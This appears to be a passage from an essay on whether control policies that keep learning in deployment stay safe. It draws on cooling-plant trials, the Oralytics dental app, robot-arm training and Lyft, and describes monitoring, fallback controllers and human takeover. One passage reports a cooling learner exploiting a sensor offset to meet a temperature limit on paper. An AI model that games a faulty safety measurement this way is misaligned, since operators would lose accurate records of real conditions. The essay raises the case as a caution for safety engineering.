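Waiting for failures is a poor way to monitor safety. If the frequency of low water rose from one day in 1,000 to one in 100, operators would still wait 100 days on average for the first such day. They can detect the change earlier by tracking the lowest level each evening. With a pump that loses 2% of its output a year, this level falls by about 18 centimetres a year on comparable evenings. If it normally varies by 5 centimetres from one evening to the next, the average over 30 evenings has a standard error of about 0.9 centimetres. After three months, the monthly average would be about 4 centimetres lower, too large a drop to be chance. Operators would then have most of a year to act before the average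 evening reached the three-metre limit, though an unusually bad evening could reach it sooner.

They could first narrow the operational design domain. The worn pump delivers 440 cubic metres an hour, so the policy keeps its original margin as long as peak demand is no more than 480. On evenings when demand is expected to be higher, a human operator could fill the tank beforehand. Meanwhile, engineers would update the simulator with the pump's measured output, retrain the policy and test it.

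The new version should also pass tests under the old conditions, because old conditions often return. Summer demand comes back every year, and a mechanic may restore the pump to its original output. Anisimov and colleagues found in their grid games that adapting a policy to a new layout can make it unsafe in the old one.

A monitor only detects changes in what it measures, and several small changes may be harmless separately but dangerous together. If the level sensor starts to read too high, the records look normal while the real level falls. A learner that relies on the same sensor would get the same wrong readings, so operators need an independent measurement whether the policy is fixed or still learning.

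### The cooling trials

Google, DeepMind and the building systems company Trane let neural networks control the cooling of two real sites while retraining them every day. One was a university campus. The other combined shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the system chose its settings every five minutes:

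1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed rules, such as a permitted range for the temperature of the chilled water.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 limits on sensor readings.
3. The system discarded any combination that might break a limit, adding a safety margin where the ten networks disagreed.
4. From the rest, it usually chose the combination with the lowest cautious estimate of energy use. About 5% of the time, it tried a promising combination whose effects were less certain.

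Even the exploratory choices had to pass the checks in the first three steps. On each day it was in control, the system made 288 decisions, about 14 of them exploratory. Hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run, because a wrong decision could not be corrected quickly. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours.

The site's existing controller, which follows fixed rules, ran the plant by default until an operator switched to the learning system. It took back control automatically if the learning system broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or could find no permitted settings. Staff could also disconnect the learning system whenever they were uncomfortable with its choices, and only a person could switch it back on.

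The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. After adjusting for weather and cooling demand, Luo and colleagues found energy savings of about 9% and 13%. The learning system broke the limits on sensor readings about as often as the existing controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout".

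The trials show that a deep network can learn in operation without obvious harm, but they don't show that this learning was necessary. Luo and colleagues compared the network with hand-written rules, not with a frozen copy. The energy savings grew over time, which might reflect learning, but the team also fixed software during the trial, and the autumn weather left more room to save energy. They say that changing conditions made it infeasible to compare different versions of the system in the time available.

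Conditions did change. Dirt and mineral deposits reduce a chiller's capacity over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. Temperature sensors drift, then jump when somebody recalibrates them. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The system learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet the limit.

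That saved energy and was correct if the main sensor was accurate. If the sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the same behaviour would have sent out water that was too warm while every record showed the limit being met. Someone would have complained, because the error would have affected comfort, but a learner that adapts to a faulty safety sensor in a chemical plant might receive no such warning.

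### Oralytics

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages dental patients to brush their teeth. Twice a day, a learning algorithm decides whether to send a participant a message. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial with 79 participants that ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Each participant took part for 70 days, and the algorithm updated itself every Sunday with data from all participants.

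The learner is a linear statistical model with five inputs, including the time of day and how well the person has brushed recently. Because it is not a deep network, its success is weak evidence that deep networks can learn safely. The trial is more useful as an example of how to run any system that changes while people depend on it.

The team planned in advance for failures. Every morning, the software prepared a schedule for all 70 days, so a phone that lost contact could follow the last schedule it had received. If the software could not build a schedule, it chose each message with a 50% chance. If new data were faulty or missing, it stored what it had but did not learn from it.

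All three rules came into use. The learning service went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. Both times, participants' phones fell back on earlier schedules. Another fault corrupted the stored data of seven participants, who had to be left out of the analysis.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), by members of the same team, describes how they watched for problems. The software immediately emailed engineers about anything that could affect participants or damage the data, and staff checked daily whether anyone was receiving too many or too few messages. Staff once noticed that only a small fraction of participants had any messages scheduled. Another part of the system had stopped waiting for the algorithm's output and had sent out blank schedules. Engineers fixed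 the fault the next business day. As of spring 2024, the algorithm itself had caused no problem in the most serious category.

The faults the team reports came mostly from connections, databases and time limits, not from bad learning. A fixed policy that depends on live data could have many of the same faults. But a learning policy can also train on faulty data in its next update, so the team excluded such data.

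It is also hard to tell whether a system has learned anything. Trella and colleagues reran the trial 500 times in a simulation where messages had no effect in a given situation, then compared the results with the real algorithm's estimates. The algorithm had learned, at least in the evening, that messages helped people who brushed poorly, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. For a similar group in the morning, the apparent learning was probably due to chance. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) notes that every participant received the learning version, so the trial cannot show whether a fixed policy would have done worse.

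### Robots and ride-hailing

HIL-SERL, a system that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, presented in 2024, trains real robot arms on tasks such as inserting computer parts and fitting a timing belt. A person watches and takes over with a hand controller when the arm is about to fail, and the corrections become training data. The arms reached near-perfect success on most tasks within one to two and a half hours. Software also limits how hard the arm can push, since a person may react too slowly to prevent a collision.

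This learning happens on real hardware, but under constant supervision and for an afternoon, after which the policy can be frozen. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a method that is closer to periodic retraining than to letting a robot change by itself while it works. In each round, the robots attempt a task with occasional human corrections, and engineers retrain the policy on the results before the next round. This roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

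In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft let the algorithm that matches drivers with riders update itself from live results. Each match moves a driver, which changes the choices available for the next match. According to Behdin and colleagues, the system brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year and shortened pickup times. Before using it everywhere, Lyft alternated between the new and old methods in live service to compare them.

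### What made live learning tolerable

| System | What a bad policy could do | How quickly | What could limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Make rooms uncomfortable or strain equipment | Minutes to hours | Fixed rules, automatic handover, operators |
| Oralytics | Annoy participants or fail to encourage them | Days | Earlier schedules, random messages, staff |
| Lyft | Make riders wait longer | Minutes | Returning to the old matching method |
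| Robot arms in training | Damage the arm or the parts | Less than a second | Limits on force, a person with a controller |

In most of these systems, one bad decision does little harm and people can correct the next one. The robot arm is the exception, so its developers limited its force and had a person watch it constantly. The range of actions is also narrow. Oralytics can only send a message or not, and the cooling system could choose only settings within limits agreed by engineers. In a steep dive, an aircraft has a wider range of possible actions, and there is no time for people to correct a bad decision.

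Most of the fallbacks are also fixed. The cooling system handed control to hand-written rules, and Oralytics fell back on a stored schedule or the equivalent of a coin toss. If changing conditions always made fixed policies unsafe, these learners would gradually lose their protection. Their developers assumed that a simple fixed rule with a generous safety margin would stay safe longer than a finely tuned one. The same reasoning supports trying a larger safety margin for a frozen policy before letting it learn.

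In SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, a fixed cautious policy likewise provides the safety, and learning in operation buys performance.

### A comparison that would answer the question

Researchers could start three copies of the same policy in a simulated waterworks. They would freeze the first, retrain the second every three months with an approval test each time, and let the third learn every night. A separate team would choose how demand, pumps and sensors change over twenty years and keep those changes secret. The researchers would have to tune the third copy's hyperparameters using only the first few months, as Mesbahi and colleagues propose. Some old conditions should return late in the test to show whether the policies have forgotten how to handle them.

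Researchers should use a measure of harm as the main outcome, such as the number of simulated lifetimes in which the tank runs empty, and report electricity costs separately. If the tank runs empty in 2% of lifetimes under one approach and 1% under another, they would need about 2,300 lifetimes for each approach to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also include a fixed policy with a larger safety margin. Otherwise, the learning policy might do better only because the fixed policy was tuned with too little margin.

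The cooling trials suggest a way to repeat the comparison on real equipment. Operators could alternate daily between the current version of a learning system and a frozen copy from its first day, using the same safety filter for both. They would compare how often the filter intervened on days with similar weather and demand. If interventions rose from month to month for the frozen copy but not for the learning system, the fixed policy would be becoming less safe.

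That alone would not justify learning in operation, because an approved update every few months might remove the difference. Learning in operation improves safety only if it also leads to less harm than regular retraining, counting any harm done during learning.
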